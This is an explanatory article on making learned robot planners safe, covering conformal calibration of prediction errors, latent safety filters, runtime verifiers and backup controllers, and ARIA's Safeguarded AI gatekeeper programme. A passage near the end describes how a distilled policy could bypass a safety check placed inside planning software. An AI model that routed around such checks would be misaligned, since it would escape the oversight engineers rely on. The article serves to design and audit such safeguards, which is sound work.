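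If all 100 runs, including the next one, come from the same conditions, the next run's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, leaving ties aside. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the 10 highest, so the next run has a 90% probability of staying within the margin at all 20 steps.

For n calibration runs and an allowed error rate α, the margin is the kth smallest score, with

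k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The probability that the next score is at most the margin is then at least 1 − α. With a margin of 0.08 radians, the slow movement that ends at a predicted 0.9 passes. With a margin of 0.15 it fails.

"Split" refers to keeping the calibration runs separate from the training data. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so a margin based on training errors would usually be too small. The engineer scores whole runs because, with a separate 90% margin for each of the 20 steps, the misses could fall in different runs and every run might contain one.

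The formula also sets a minimum number of runs. The rank k can't exceed the number of scores, n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. An error rate of 10% needs at least 9 runs, one in a thousand needs 999, and one in a million needs 999,999. At one run per minute, nonstop, 999 runs take about 17 hours and 999,999 take almost two years. With the minimum number of runs, the margin is the largest error in the set, so a single bad run determines it.

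### What exchangeability requires

The rank argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration runs and the future run doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent runs under constant conditions satisfy this. Runs on an arm whose gear is wearing out don't, because later runs tend to have larger errors. If the error grows even slightly with every run, the next score always exceeds all 99 earlier ones, so the true coverage is zero although the calculation still gives 90%.

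A planner can break the assumption even when the arm is stable. If the calibration runs follow movements that an operator chose, they contain few of the plans that the planner's search selects, and a search tends to select plans the model is wrong about. Collecting the runs from the planner itself does not solve this, because the margin determines which plans the planner may accept. Installing a new margin changes the plans, so the calibration runs no longer represent them. The engineer can instead set the margin first, then estimate the finished system's failure rate by counting failures in fresh runs. If the rate is too high, the engineer must start again.

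### Coverage is an average

A coverage rate of 90% is an average over all runs, so some plans can have a much lower chance of staying within the margin. Suppose one run in ten takes the arm close to the person, whose body then partly hides the arm from the camera. If the error exceeds the margin in all of these runs and in no others, coverage is still 90%, even though the margin fails in every run where the person needs its protection. The engineer can calibrate only on runs near the person, but limiting failures to one in a thousand then requires at least 999 such runs.

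The stated rate is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. With 999 runs and a level of one in a thousand, the margin is the largest score. New runs will exceed it more than 0.1% of the time if all 999 scores missed the worst 0.1% of cases. The probability of this is 0.999⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 37%, and the probability that the true rate is above 0.2% is still about 14%. The engineer needs nearly 3,000 runs to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%. Developers who report a conformal level should therefore also report the number of calibration runs.

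### Planning with calibrated latent errors

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete planner built around this idea. The planner works from camera images, and one of its test tasks is Reacher, the two-joint arm.

The world model is a JEPA in the style of LeWorldModel. For Reacher, its encoder turns an image into five numbers. The state also includes how those numbers changed since the previous image, because a single image doesn't show speed.

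The researchers then compared predicted and actual latent states on recorded transitions. They fitted an ellipsoid to the errors e to capture the directions in which the model tends to miss, and used conformal prediction to set its size. The score is eᵀΣ⁻¹e, where the matrix Σ gives the ellipsoid's shape. They allowed each step an error rate of δ/T to keep the total for a plan of T steps to at most δ. With δ = 0.1 and ten steps, each step needs 99% coverage, since ten chances of 1% add up to at most 10%.

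The planner uses system level synthesis, a method from control theory that chooses a trajectory together with rules for correcting deviations from it. The planner uses the ellipsoids to calculate how far the errors can push the state despite these corrections, which gives a tube around the planned trajectory. Without the corrections, compounding errors could soon make the tube too wide to be useful.

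A small classifier defines the safety condition by giving a latent state a positive score if it looks safe. For Reacher, the condition was that the second joint stay out of the range from −2.88 to −2.45 radians, where the arm folds back on itself. The researchers trained the classifier on rendered images of poses inside and outside this range. They used held-out images of forbidden poses to set a threshold so that only a chosen share of such images scores above it. The whole tube must score above this threshold and stay inside a region that contains 90% of the calibration states. The second requirement makes the planner less likely to enter latent states where nobody has measured the error.

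The researchers tested two more tasks. In Cube, a robot arm carries a cube and has to keep its gripper below 9 centimetres. In Rope, two arms carry a rope over an obstacle shaped like a speed bump. The table gives the share of trials without a violation, over 35 start and goal conditions per task.

| Task | Full method | Same constraint, no tube | Latent safety filter | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
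| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |

The tubes evidently matter for Cube and Rope. On Reacher the constraint alone was enough, so that task provides little evidence about calibration. The latent safety filter did worse on Rope than no constraint at all, which may partly reflect how the researchers adapted it to their tasks. With the full method, the robot both stayed safe and reached the goal in 100% of Reacher trials, 94% of Cube trials and 89% of Rope trials. All these trials were simulated. The researchers also ran the rope task on real arms, but without the safety constraint.

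The theorem in *Pixels to Proofs* guarantees that the latent state stays in the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ, if errors in use are exchangeable with the calibration errors and the ellipsoids along the planned trajectory are large enough for the states the robot actually visits. The tube calculation also treats the network as linear near the plan, and the theorem includes no separate margin for the resulting error. The robot can still be unsafe when the latent state stays in the tube, because the classifier has its own error rate, which the theorem doesn't include.

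Nath and colleagues chose modest levels, with an error rate of 0.1 for Reacher and Cube and 0.4 for Rope. Even if these figures cover a whole plan, the Rope guarantee is only 60%. The perfect score in 35 trials doesn't replace that guarantee, since a system that fails in 8% of trials would still pass 35 in a row about one time in twenty.

It is also unclear whether the calibration data were separate from the training data. The main text describes the calibration transitions as held out, but according to the appendix, they came from the same expert runs that the researchers used to train the models. If the models were trained on these transitions, the measured errors are too small. The calibration set was large, with 200,000 transitions for Reacher, but neighbouring transitions in a run resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of transitions from separate runs.

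### Turning predictions into distances

A tube in latent space is hard to inspect because nobody can say how wide it is in centimetres. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) converts the predictions into physical quantities before checking them. The task is to park a vehicle using overhead images, without hitting anything or leaving the permitted area. In one version, the vehicle is a tractor with a trailer, which must also not jackknife.

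They train LeWorldModel, freeze it and add two models. A motion predictor turns the predicted latent states into positions and headings relative to the vehicle's current pose. A decoder marks which parts of the current image are unsafe to occupy. Both learn from physical labels from the simulator. For the two-joint arm, a decoder for θ0 takes the place of the motion predictor.

Calibration works as in the example with 99 runs. Each of 1,000 held-out trajectories gets one score, its largest error over all time steps and coordinates. Positions and angles have different units and errors grow over time, so the researchers first divide each error by its typical scale. With α = 0.05, the margin is the 951st smallest score. This margin defines a tube of possible poses around the predicted path, and a plan passes only if every pose in the tube is safe. A small uncertainty in the hitch angle means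 the trailer might occupy a wide area, even when the predicted path is nearly straight.

The last part is a backup check called a shield. It starts with a plan that only brakes to a standstill. If that plan's tube is safe, the shield tests a plan that keeps the first 0.2 seconds of the proposed manoeuvre and then brakes, then one that keeps 0.4 seconds, and so on. It stops at the first failure and returns the last plan that passed, so the vehicle always has a checked way to stop. The planner applies the shield to every candidate it samples, then to the weighted average of the candidates. The average needs its own check because averaging a plan that passes a pillar on the left with one that passes it on the right can produce a plan that hits the pillar.

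The tests covered three settings: a car and a tractor-trailer in simple simulated car parks, and a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real one. Each setting had 96 scenarios, 288 in total, half of them forward and half reverse parking. Success meant stopping within 0.8 metres and 15 degrees of the target without any violation.

| Version | Car | Tractor-trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
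| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without error margins | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Penalty on predicted clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

The full version had no observed violations in the 288 trials. In its failed trials, the vehicle didn't reach the target. Without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials ended in a violation.

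The method in the bottom row is the closest to a guardrail objective. Its planner uses the latent states to predict the distance to the nearest obstacle and adds a large fixed penalty when that distance is negative. Violations occurred in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of trials. This version also lacks the motion predictor, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to penalties. Still, the results show that a system with a large fixed penalty on a learned safety estimate can be unsafe in more than a third of trials.

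The theorem has a precise scope. If the vehicle executes a returned plan without replanning, it satisfies the physical constraints at the end of every 0.2-second block with a probability of at least 95%. This holds under several conditions:

- The initial braking plan passed the check.
- The plan that the planner selects is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories.
- The calibration covers the full length of the plan, including the braking.
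- The decoded map never shows an unsafe place as safe, and obstacles don't move.

The experiments don't meet all of these conditions. The controller replanned after every block, but the theorem assumes that it doesn't. The calibration trajectories came from recorded expert and controller actions, while the planner selects its plan after sampling up to 1,344 candidates per cycle for the car. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues state that coverage doesn't hold for all candidates at once and that the selected plan must satisfy the assumption separately. The calibration covers only motion errors, so the guarantee doesn't cover obstacles that the decoder misses. At the top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle can also travel 30 centimetres between two checked moments.

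Even with every condition met, 95% per plan is a weak guarantee for a whole manoeuvre. One tractor-trailer run took 25.4 seconds, and each plan covers 4.8 seconds, so the run needs six plans in a row. If each has an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 30%. The observed record is much better, with zero violations in 288 trials. If the trials were independent, that would support a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. But this evidence comes from ordinary testing, and it applies only to scenarios like the simulated ones.

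### How a latent safety filter learns its value function

JEPA-Shield checks complete plans. A latent safety filter usually checks one action at a time, so it needs a value function to estimate what can still happen afterwards.

It builds on a margin function ℓ(s), which is positive when state s is safe and negative when it is a failure. The value of a state is the worst margin that the system will encounter if it takes the best possible evasive action from now on:

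V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. For the arm, let ℓ = 1 − θ0, and suppose the motor can reduce the link's speed by at most 0.02 radians per step. If the link is at 0.95 and moving at 0.04 per step, the arm brakes to 0.02, moves to 0.97 and stops there. The value is 0.03, so the arm is still safe. If it is moving at 0.08, braking takes it through 1.01 and 1.05 to 1.07, and the value is −0.07. The margin is 0.05 in both cases, but in the second the violation is already unavoidable.

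Nobody can solve this equation exactly for a latent state with hundreds of entries, so researchers approximate it with reinforcement learning inside the world model. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier trained on these labels serves as ℓ. One network, the actor, proposes evasive actions, and another, the critic, estimates the value Q(z, a) of taking action a in latent state z. Training moves the critic's estimate towards

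(1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

where z′ is the predicted next state. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes the learning stable, and as it approaches 1 the formula turns into the exact equation. In use, the filter lets an action through if its Q is above a threshold and otherwise substitutes the actor's evasive action. Kim and colleagues trained the filter for their wax experiment in this way, using a world model built from 180 remotely controlled lifts of the pan.

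In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) identify two weaknesses in this method. A classifier's output is nearly constant on each side of the boundary and jumps in between, so the value gives almost no warning until the boundary is very close. The critic is also trained mainly on the actor's evasive actions, but in use it must evaluate the actions of the robot's ordinary policy. The researchers trained a smoother margin function and added the ordinary policy's actions to the training data. They also replaced the abrupt switch with a rule that selects the action closest to the proposed one among those that preserve at least a set share of the current value.

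Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a real arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets, with 60 trials per method. Without a filter, the arm spilled the sweets in 62% of trials. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm failed to lift the bag in 62% of trials. The new filter also prevented every spill, and the arm failed to lift the bag in only 20% of trials. They acknowledge that the method cannot have formal guarantees because its representation, dynamics and value function are learned.

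### How many safe actions a calibrated filter refuses

Conformal prediction can give such a filter a statistical guarantee. The engineer collects actions that led to failure, computes a danger score for each, and sets the threshold so that a new dangerous action gets through with probability at most δ. This works with any score, even a useless one, because the filter can always meet the bound by refusing nearly every action. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that the robot will get any work done.

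*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this conservatism in a simulation where a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The block appears only in the camera image. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows.

The researchers compared three sources for the filter's latent state: the planner's own world model, a world model also trained to predict the safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. They gave each filter the same level, δ = 0.02, and set each threshold with 598 recorded hazards.

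| Latent state | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the planner's world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| From the jointly trained world model | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| From the separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, as the theory predicts. The column for block hazards shows that the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Its average stayed near 2% because it caught nearly all the other hazards. Its encoder had left the block out of the latent state. The researchers tested this filter on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other. It made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.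 With the separate encoder, the filter decided correctly in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

To find out how much of the caution comes from the latent state itself, the researchers divided latent states and actions into cells of similar cases. A filter that makes one decision per cell and refuses every recorded hazard must also refuse every safe action that shares a cell with a hazard. The share of such safe actions, which they call the overlap, was 96% to 97% for the planner's latent state and 44% to 46% for the safety encoder's. These figures depend on the size of the cells, and the real filters refused fewer actions because a trained classifier can distinguish cases within a cell. But calculating the overlap requires only labelled records, so an engineer can compare encoders before building a filter.

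Stricter levels make the filters refuse more safe actions. When the researchers lowered δ from 2% to 0.2%, the share refused rose from 30% to 67% with the planner's latent state, and from 16% to 28% with the safety encoder. Setting δ to one in a million would require far more recorded hazards than they had, and these filters would probably then refuse almost every action.

The filters also changed how often the planner succeeded. Without a filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The filter with the separate encoder cut these rates to 6% and 1% without reducing the number of goals reached. With the other two filters, at most 1% of episodes ended against a wall, largely because these filters stopped the ball in most episodes.

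The guarantee applies to a single action, given that the action is a hazard. About 17% of actions in the recorded data were hazards. If the filter accepts 2% of them, roughly one action in 300 is an accepted hazard, and an episode of 60 such actions has up to a 20% chance of containing one. The calibration used random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to a planner's proposed actions for future work, so no theorem covers the measured results with the planner.

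### A learned barrier that failed on new obstacles

In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) document a learned filter that failed. They planned movements for a simulated seven-joint arm in a latent space learned from its joint angles and hand positions. A network assigned each state a barrier value B, positive for safe states, and each planning step had to keep at least a set fraction of it. If a step didn't, a correction moved the latent state in the direction that raises B. A geometric simulator checked every finished plan for collisions independently of the learned barrier.

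Plans reached the target without a collision in 75.6% of cases with one fixed obstacle and 83.8% with four possible obstacle positions. When position, height and radius were all random, the rate fell to 33.0% at the best setting, where about 60% of plans collided.

The researchers blame too little training data and a mismatch between training and use. The barrier was trained on the movements of a planner that ignored obstacles, but in use the corrections led the planner to other states. On average, B was already −0.28 before a correction, which means the state was unsafe. The rule then allows the arm to remain inside the obstacle, because a step that has to preserve 95% of −0.28 only needs to reach −0.27.

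Conformal calibration would not have prevented this problem if the calibration runs had come from the same planner that ignored obstacles, because those runs would have matched the training data, not the states the corrected planner visits. Calibrating on runs of the corrected planner with random obstacles would have exposed the problem, probably by producing a threshold so strict that the arm could hardly move.

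### Comparison with a bound from a formal model

The proof for the arm and a conformal margin can both support the statement that θ0 stays at or below 1, but in different ways.

| | Bound from a formal model | Conformal margin |
|---|---|---|
| What one assumes | The stated dynamics and limits, such as a disturbance of at most 0.004 | Calibration runs and future runs are exchangeable |
| Which cases it covers | Every case that the model permits | Cases on average |
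| Rarest failure rate | As low as the premises can justify | One in n + 1, for n calibration runs |
| Who can check the calculation | Anyone with the proof | Anyone with the scores |
| Who can check the assumption | Someone who can measure the motor | Someone who knows how the runs were collected, or can repeat them |

A bound is sound if the true failure probability never exceeds it when the assumptions hold. A conformal level is sound only as an average over possible calibration sets. The true rate for the one margin the engineer installs may be higher, as the 37% figure for 999 runs shows. A regulator who needs a limit for a particular machine should ask for the version with a confidence level, which takes about three times as many runs.

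Defenders of conformal methods can fairly object that the formal premise, "never more than 0.004", also comes from a finite number of measurements. If the engineer has only those measurements, the proof is no better founded than the conformal margin. The formal model has an advantage when there is a further reason for the limit, which repeating the same runs can't supply. Here, the engineer derived the 0.004 from the torque and the inertia of the link, and a clutch that slips above a certain torque would enforce it physically.

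An explicit model also makes rare failures easier to certify, because it lets engineers combine evidence about separate parts. Suppose a collision requires both a wrong command from the controller and a failed emergency stop. If each happens at most once in 1,000 tasks and the two are independent, a collision happens at most once in a million tasks. Engineers can support each figure with a few thousand tests, whereas testing the complete system to the same level takes at least 999,999 runs. Independence is a strong assumption, and a shared power supply or camera would break it, but an inspector can check for such shared parts by tracing the cables.

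A proof about a plan can use a conformal margin as its error limit, which combines the two kinds of evidence. *Pixels to Proofs* does this with errors in the latent state, and JEPA-Shield does it with errors in metres and degrees. Physical units make JEPA-Shield's assumptions easier to dispute, because a driving instructor could judge whether a 20-centimetre margin is plausible for a trailer, but nobody can judge an ellipsoid in a 24-dimensional latent state by inspection.

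Conformal calibration has a practical advantage for a model that nobody can read, because an outside laboratory can perform it without access to the network's weights. The laboratory needs the frozen system, the robot and enough time to collect its own runs, and it doesn't have to trust the developer's scores. It does have to decide which conditions the runs should represent, and the guarantee covers only those conditions.

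## Checking a learned planner against a formal model in operation

The two designs can work together in one system, because Dalrymple and colleagues allow any kind of AI at the core as long as the verifier approves every output. An objective-driven planner can propose actions, while a separate formal model and verifier determine which ones reach the motors.

Control engineers call this kind of arrangement the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an untrusted high-performance controller that runs the system in normal conditions, a simple safe controller that takes over in dangerous ones, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. It suits learned planners because the safety argument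 doesn't depend on verifying the planner. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a complement to design-time checks, since complete verification of realistic learned systems isn't yet feasible.

The formal model can be much simpler than the planner it checks. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Similarly, choosing a good movement for the arm may take a large network, but a short calculation is enough to reject a dangerous one.

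### One command from proposal to motor

Suppose the planner uses a JEPA and plans to turn the first link towards the person. As before, a command moves the link by at most 0.02 radians per step, and the disturbance is at most 0.004 radians. The joint sensor is accurate to 0.002 radians. A brake can lock the joint at any time, after which the link coasts at most 0.01 radians.

1. The planner searches over its latent states and proposes a command of 0.02.
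2. The system translates the proposal into physical variables. This is easy here, because the joint sensor reads 0.95 and the command is already in radians.
3. The verifier adds up the worst cases: 0.95 + 0.002 + 0.02 + 0.004 + 0.01 = 0.986.
4. The result is below 1, so the motor executes the command.

At the next step the sensor reads 0.97 and the planner proposes 0.02 again. The sum is 1.006, so the verifier rejects the command and applies the brake, which stops the link at 0.982 or less. If the planner had proposed 0.01, the sum would have been 0.996 and the command would have passed. The verifier can check the direction of the hand, θ0 + θ1/2, in the same way.

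The guarantee holds from step to step because the check allows for coasting. Every accepted command leaves the link where the brake can still stop it in time, whatever the planner proposes next. In the general conditions given by Mootz and colleagues, a state is recoverable if the backup, starting there, avoids every failure and ends in a set of safe states that it never leaves. If the system starts in a recoverable state and the verifier accepts only actions that lead to recoverable states, the system stays safe for any number of steps. For the arm, every angle up to 0.99 is recoverable. JEPA-Shield's braking check has the same structure, but it relies on a learned motion model.

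The verifier predicts the next angle with its own model, as the monitor in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) does, so it never has to read θ0 from a predicted latent state. Errors in the JEPA's predictions therefore can't take the arm past the limit, but they make the arm less useful because the verifier stops it more often.

The backup also limits how freely the planner can act. With a worn brake that lets the link coast by 0.05 radians, the verifier would have to reject a command of 0.02 at any reading above 0.924, instead of 0.964. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this limitation for mobile robots that follow a path. Its system recalculates the region from which a backup controller can recover under current conditions,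 and switches between several backups to enlarge that region. In tests, the system stayed safe under injected faults and protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating demonstrations.

### What people still have to trust

The safety of the arm now depends on the joint sensor, the brake, the verifier and the stated limit on the motor's disturbance. Engineers can test each of these separately. They also have to account for delays. If the sensor reading is one step old, the link may have moved another 0.024 radians since, and the verifier must add that to the sum.

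Locating the person is harder. The fixed limit of θ0 = 1 works only if the person stays beyond it. A limit that moves with the person requires detecting where they are, usually with a camera and a trained network. If the network fails to detect the person, the verifier can approve a movement that hits them even though its calculation is correct.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how such an error spreads. A robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle, and its internal state loses the obstacle's location. The world model then predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. A verifier that took the obstacle's position from the same internal state would also approve the path. This is a common-mode failure, in which components fail together because they share data or representations.

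A separate depth sensor makes the system much less likely to miss the person altogether, provided that it fails independently of the camera. A verifier that uses the planner's encoder doesn't gain this protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control, notes that duplicating a learned component gives little protection against faults in its design, and favours different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. But different sensors can still fail for the same reason, such as dust or bright sunlight, so engineers should measure how often they fail together.

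### Conditions outside the model's domain

A guarantee can stop holding after deployment because conditions change, as when the one-kilogram load raised the arm's disturbance from 0.004 to 0.006. A runtime monitor can detect such a change by comparing each measured movement with the commanded one.

Sensor error can put each of the two readings off by 0.002, so a single movement contradicts the model only if it differs from the command by more than 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008. The monitor can therefore miss a disturbance of 0.006. But if the load pushes the link in the same direction at every step, the monitor can compare readings taken five steps apart. Over five steps, the model allows the measured movement to differ from the command by at most 5 × 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.024, while the actual difference in the readings is at least 5 × 0.006 − 0.004 = 0.026. The monitor raises the alarm after five steps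 at the latest. Until then, the link could pass the limit by 0.002 radians, or more if the load also makes it coast further. A small margin in the limit would cover this, and a weight sensor in the wrist would detect the load before the arm moves.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the monitor to disable the AI system when observations contradict the world model. In their driving example, switching it off isn't enough, because a car can't safely lose its controller at speed. The car's full specification is a ranked set of rules, and its world model covers particular scenarios, including other road users, the weather and the time of day. Monitors check whether the car is still within those scenarios and start a backup action if it is about to leave them. The backup has to meet only a smaller core specification, and its world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. In sudden fog,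 for instance, the car might give up on reaching its destination and aim only to stop without hitting anything.

The brake is the arm's backup, so engineers should measure how far the arm coasts with the heaviest load the hand can lift. If they measure only with the permitted half kilogram, the backup may fail when the hand lifts more than that, which is when it is needed.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions with a learned model

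Because a latent safety filter has no stated numerical limit to compare with observations, engineers add a detector that scores how unfamiliar a latent state and action are. They set its alarm threshold using conformal prediction, which limits how often familiar cases raise false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will flag unfamiliar ones.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, show how detectors can miss dangerous actions. They trained a world model on collision-free drives of a simulated car around an obstacle. The drives covered many positions near the obstacle but little variety in steering there, because only some steering commands were safe. The model learned to predict nearly the same next state whatever the steering. When the researchers changed the steering, the predictions still resembled the training data, although the car itself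 would have gone somewhere else.

They tested three detectors near the obstacle. The first measured the distance from the predicted state to recorded ones, and its average score stayed below the alarm threshold for every change in steering they tried. The second measured disagreement among several separately trained models. The models could share the same error, and their disagreement sometimes fell as the steering moved further from the recorded commands. The third estimated how probable the prediction was under the training data. It responded best, but it still failed to flag some dangerous commands.

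The arm can have the same fault. Suppose that increasing a command moves the link by the same amount, but the model predicts only a fifth of that movement. Suppose also that the detector raises an alarm when a predicted angle differs from a familiar one by more than 0.02 radians. A command that is 0.1 larger than a familiar command changes the prediction by only 0.02, so the detector accepts it. The prediction is then wrong by 0.08 radians, which would use up the whole disturbance margin in the first proof for the arm.

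Yu and colleagues changed the training to penalise weak responses to commands in situations the data cover well. They report better detection and safer planning, including on a real mobile robot, but note that the method doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for arbitrary commands.

Another approach compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next image. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this on a simulated car that entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. A detector based on disagreement between models stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, but the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the area. Their filter then evaluated the action against the worst case in a wider range of latent states around each prediction, and steered the car away in time.

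They also tested the filter on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, some of which had originally failed, and let each filter intervene. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many of the original failures as the best competing filter.

This filter's guarantee is weak. It limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the range the filter considers. In a 100-step episode with the settings for one simulated task, the theorem allows the error to exceed that range in up to 47% of steps, and even that limit holds only with 95% probability. The theorem also assumes that the episode resembles the calibration episodes, which may not include the filter's own recovery movements. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The method also can't detect a change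 that the encoder leaves out of the latent state, such as a slipping base that the images don't show.

### Replanning, retraining and distilled policies

The system's own behavior can also invalidate a guarantee, because replanning changes which situations arise and the calibration runs may no longer represent normal use. Errors then fall outside the margin more often than the stated rate. If that rate is 10%, the chance of 20 or more such errors in 100 independent runs is only about 0.2%, so a count that high is strong evidence that conditions have changed. The engineer should then stop relying on the margin and recalibrate with runs of the system as it now operates. Replanning doesn't invalidate the formal check on the arm, because that check covers every permitted command.

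Retraining an encoder can change what a fixed cost forbids, and it also invalidates a conformal threshold. The theorem of Mootz and colleagues requires developers to fix the encoder and the danger score before they see the calibration hazards. After each retraining, developers therefore need to set a new threshold, using recorded hazards that were not in the new training data. An error rate of 2% requires at least 49 such hazards.

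There may be no visible sign when this happens, so the certificate should specify the exact version it covers. A developer can calculate a digital fingerprint from the files of the encoder, the decoder and the threshold, and record it in the certificate. The robot recalculates the fingerprint when it starts and uses only the backup if the result differs from the one in the certificate. For the arm with the formal check, the fingerprint should cover any network that supplies physical variables to the verifier, but not the planner, which developers can retrain freely.

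A fast policy that has learned to imitate the planner can bypass the check. Wang and colleagues note that such a policy may no longer use the world model, although it can keep biases it learned from the model's predictions. If the check is part of the planning software, it stops running when the policy takes over. An auditor could detect this if the log contains more motor commands than approvals. Placing the check directly in front of the motors prevents the bypass, because every command then has to pass it, whether it comes from the planner, the policy or a human operator.

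### ARIA's attempt to build the formal side

Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed at the British agency ARIA, was supposed to provide the largest test of these ideas. It centred on a "gatekeeper" that would combine a formal world model and safety specifications with AI components that propose solutions and prove them safe. According to the programme's April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA wanted to show that systems with such guarantees could also be economically competitive.

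ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. The organisation would have helped experts write world models, reasoned efficiently with those models, verified plans, and trained controllers with a backup for cases where verification failed. It would also have needed unusually strong governance and security, because these capabilities could be misused. ARIA warned in its call that it might fund nobody. Other teams were to turn the results into working products or pilots by the end of 2027, in areas such as energy, transport and healthcare.

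In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track, shortly after applications for the £18 million closed. Dalrymple gave the reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI models from the leading companies had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities ARIA had planned to fund would soon appear anyway. He also concluded that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA decided to expand its work on open-source tools for modelling and proof instead.

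ARIA later also moved the applications to cybersecurity and dropped the planned second round for physical systems, though existing projects could finish. According to the web page of Dalrymple's former programme, ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general chat service. This depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA now considers false. It also considers the need for secure software especially urgent. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director.

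Ammann set out the new plan in May 2026 in the second version of Dalrymple's programme thesis. It confirms that the £18 million went to the tools. It also states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The precedent for the cybersecurity work is HACMS, an American research programme whose formally verified software withstood attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's *funding opportunities* page lists a £20 million call for three to six teams to build verified security products. Other teams will try to break into these products, and the next deadline is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

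These decisions leave open whether gatekeepers are technically feasible, because ARIA stopped the machine-learning work before anybody had built the planned system. Dalrymple expects ordinary AI progress to supply the missing parts, but better AI would help more with writing proofs and code than with measuring how people move around robots. The programme has also dropped its planned second round of physical applications, which would have tested that harder part. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, could be very useful but provide little evidence that a gatekeeper would work for a robot arm next to a person.

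The change does reveal a problem with adoption. The original plan needed companies and governments to accept gatekeepers as a condition for releasing powerful AI, and ARIA no longer expects them to agree in time. Even a gatekeeper that worked perfectly would not protect people from a system released without one.

The combined design is still part of the programme. The 2026 thesis describes systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and a single certificate that covers all three. It lists robots in human environments among possible later applications but leaves open how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity.

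### Choosing by domain

How much of the combined design a developer can use depends on where the physical variables come from and whether the system has a safe fallback.

| Domain | Source of the variables | Fallback | What a developer could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The program's inputs and internal state | Keep the old version | A proof for every permitted input |
| Fenced robot cell | Joint sensors and a switch on the gate | Brake | A proof within measured limits |
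| Household robot | Cameras, depth sensors and touch sensors | Depends on the task | Proofs for speed and force, statistics for detecting people |
| Open-ended assistant | No adequate source for most kinds of harm | Refuse, or ask a person | Proofs for narrow permissions, tests for the rest |

Software is the best case for formal proof. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust version to behave the same as the C version and to contain none of the listed vulnerabilities. The world model defines the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A language model can write the translation, and the verifier checks it once before release, so the design needs no cameras or learned world model. The guarantee still depends on the hardware working as described, and attackers have broken into formally verified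 systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

Fencing off a robot arm simplifies its surroundings enough for engineers to use a small model. The verifier can check whether the gate is open instead of locating people. If the arm takes half a second to stop and nobody moves faster than two metres per second, a gate at least one metre beyond the arm's reach ensures that the arm stops before anyone can reach it. A learned planner can work freely inside the fence as long as every command passes the check. The guarantee then depends on the switch and brake working and on nobody climbing over the fence. An inspector can assess these conditions without knowing anything about neural networks.

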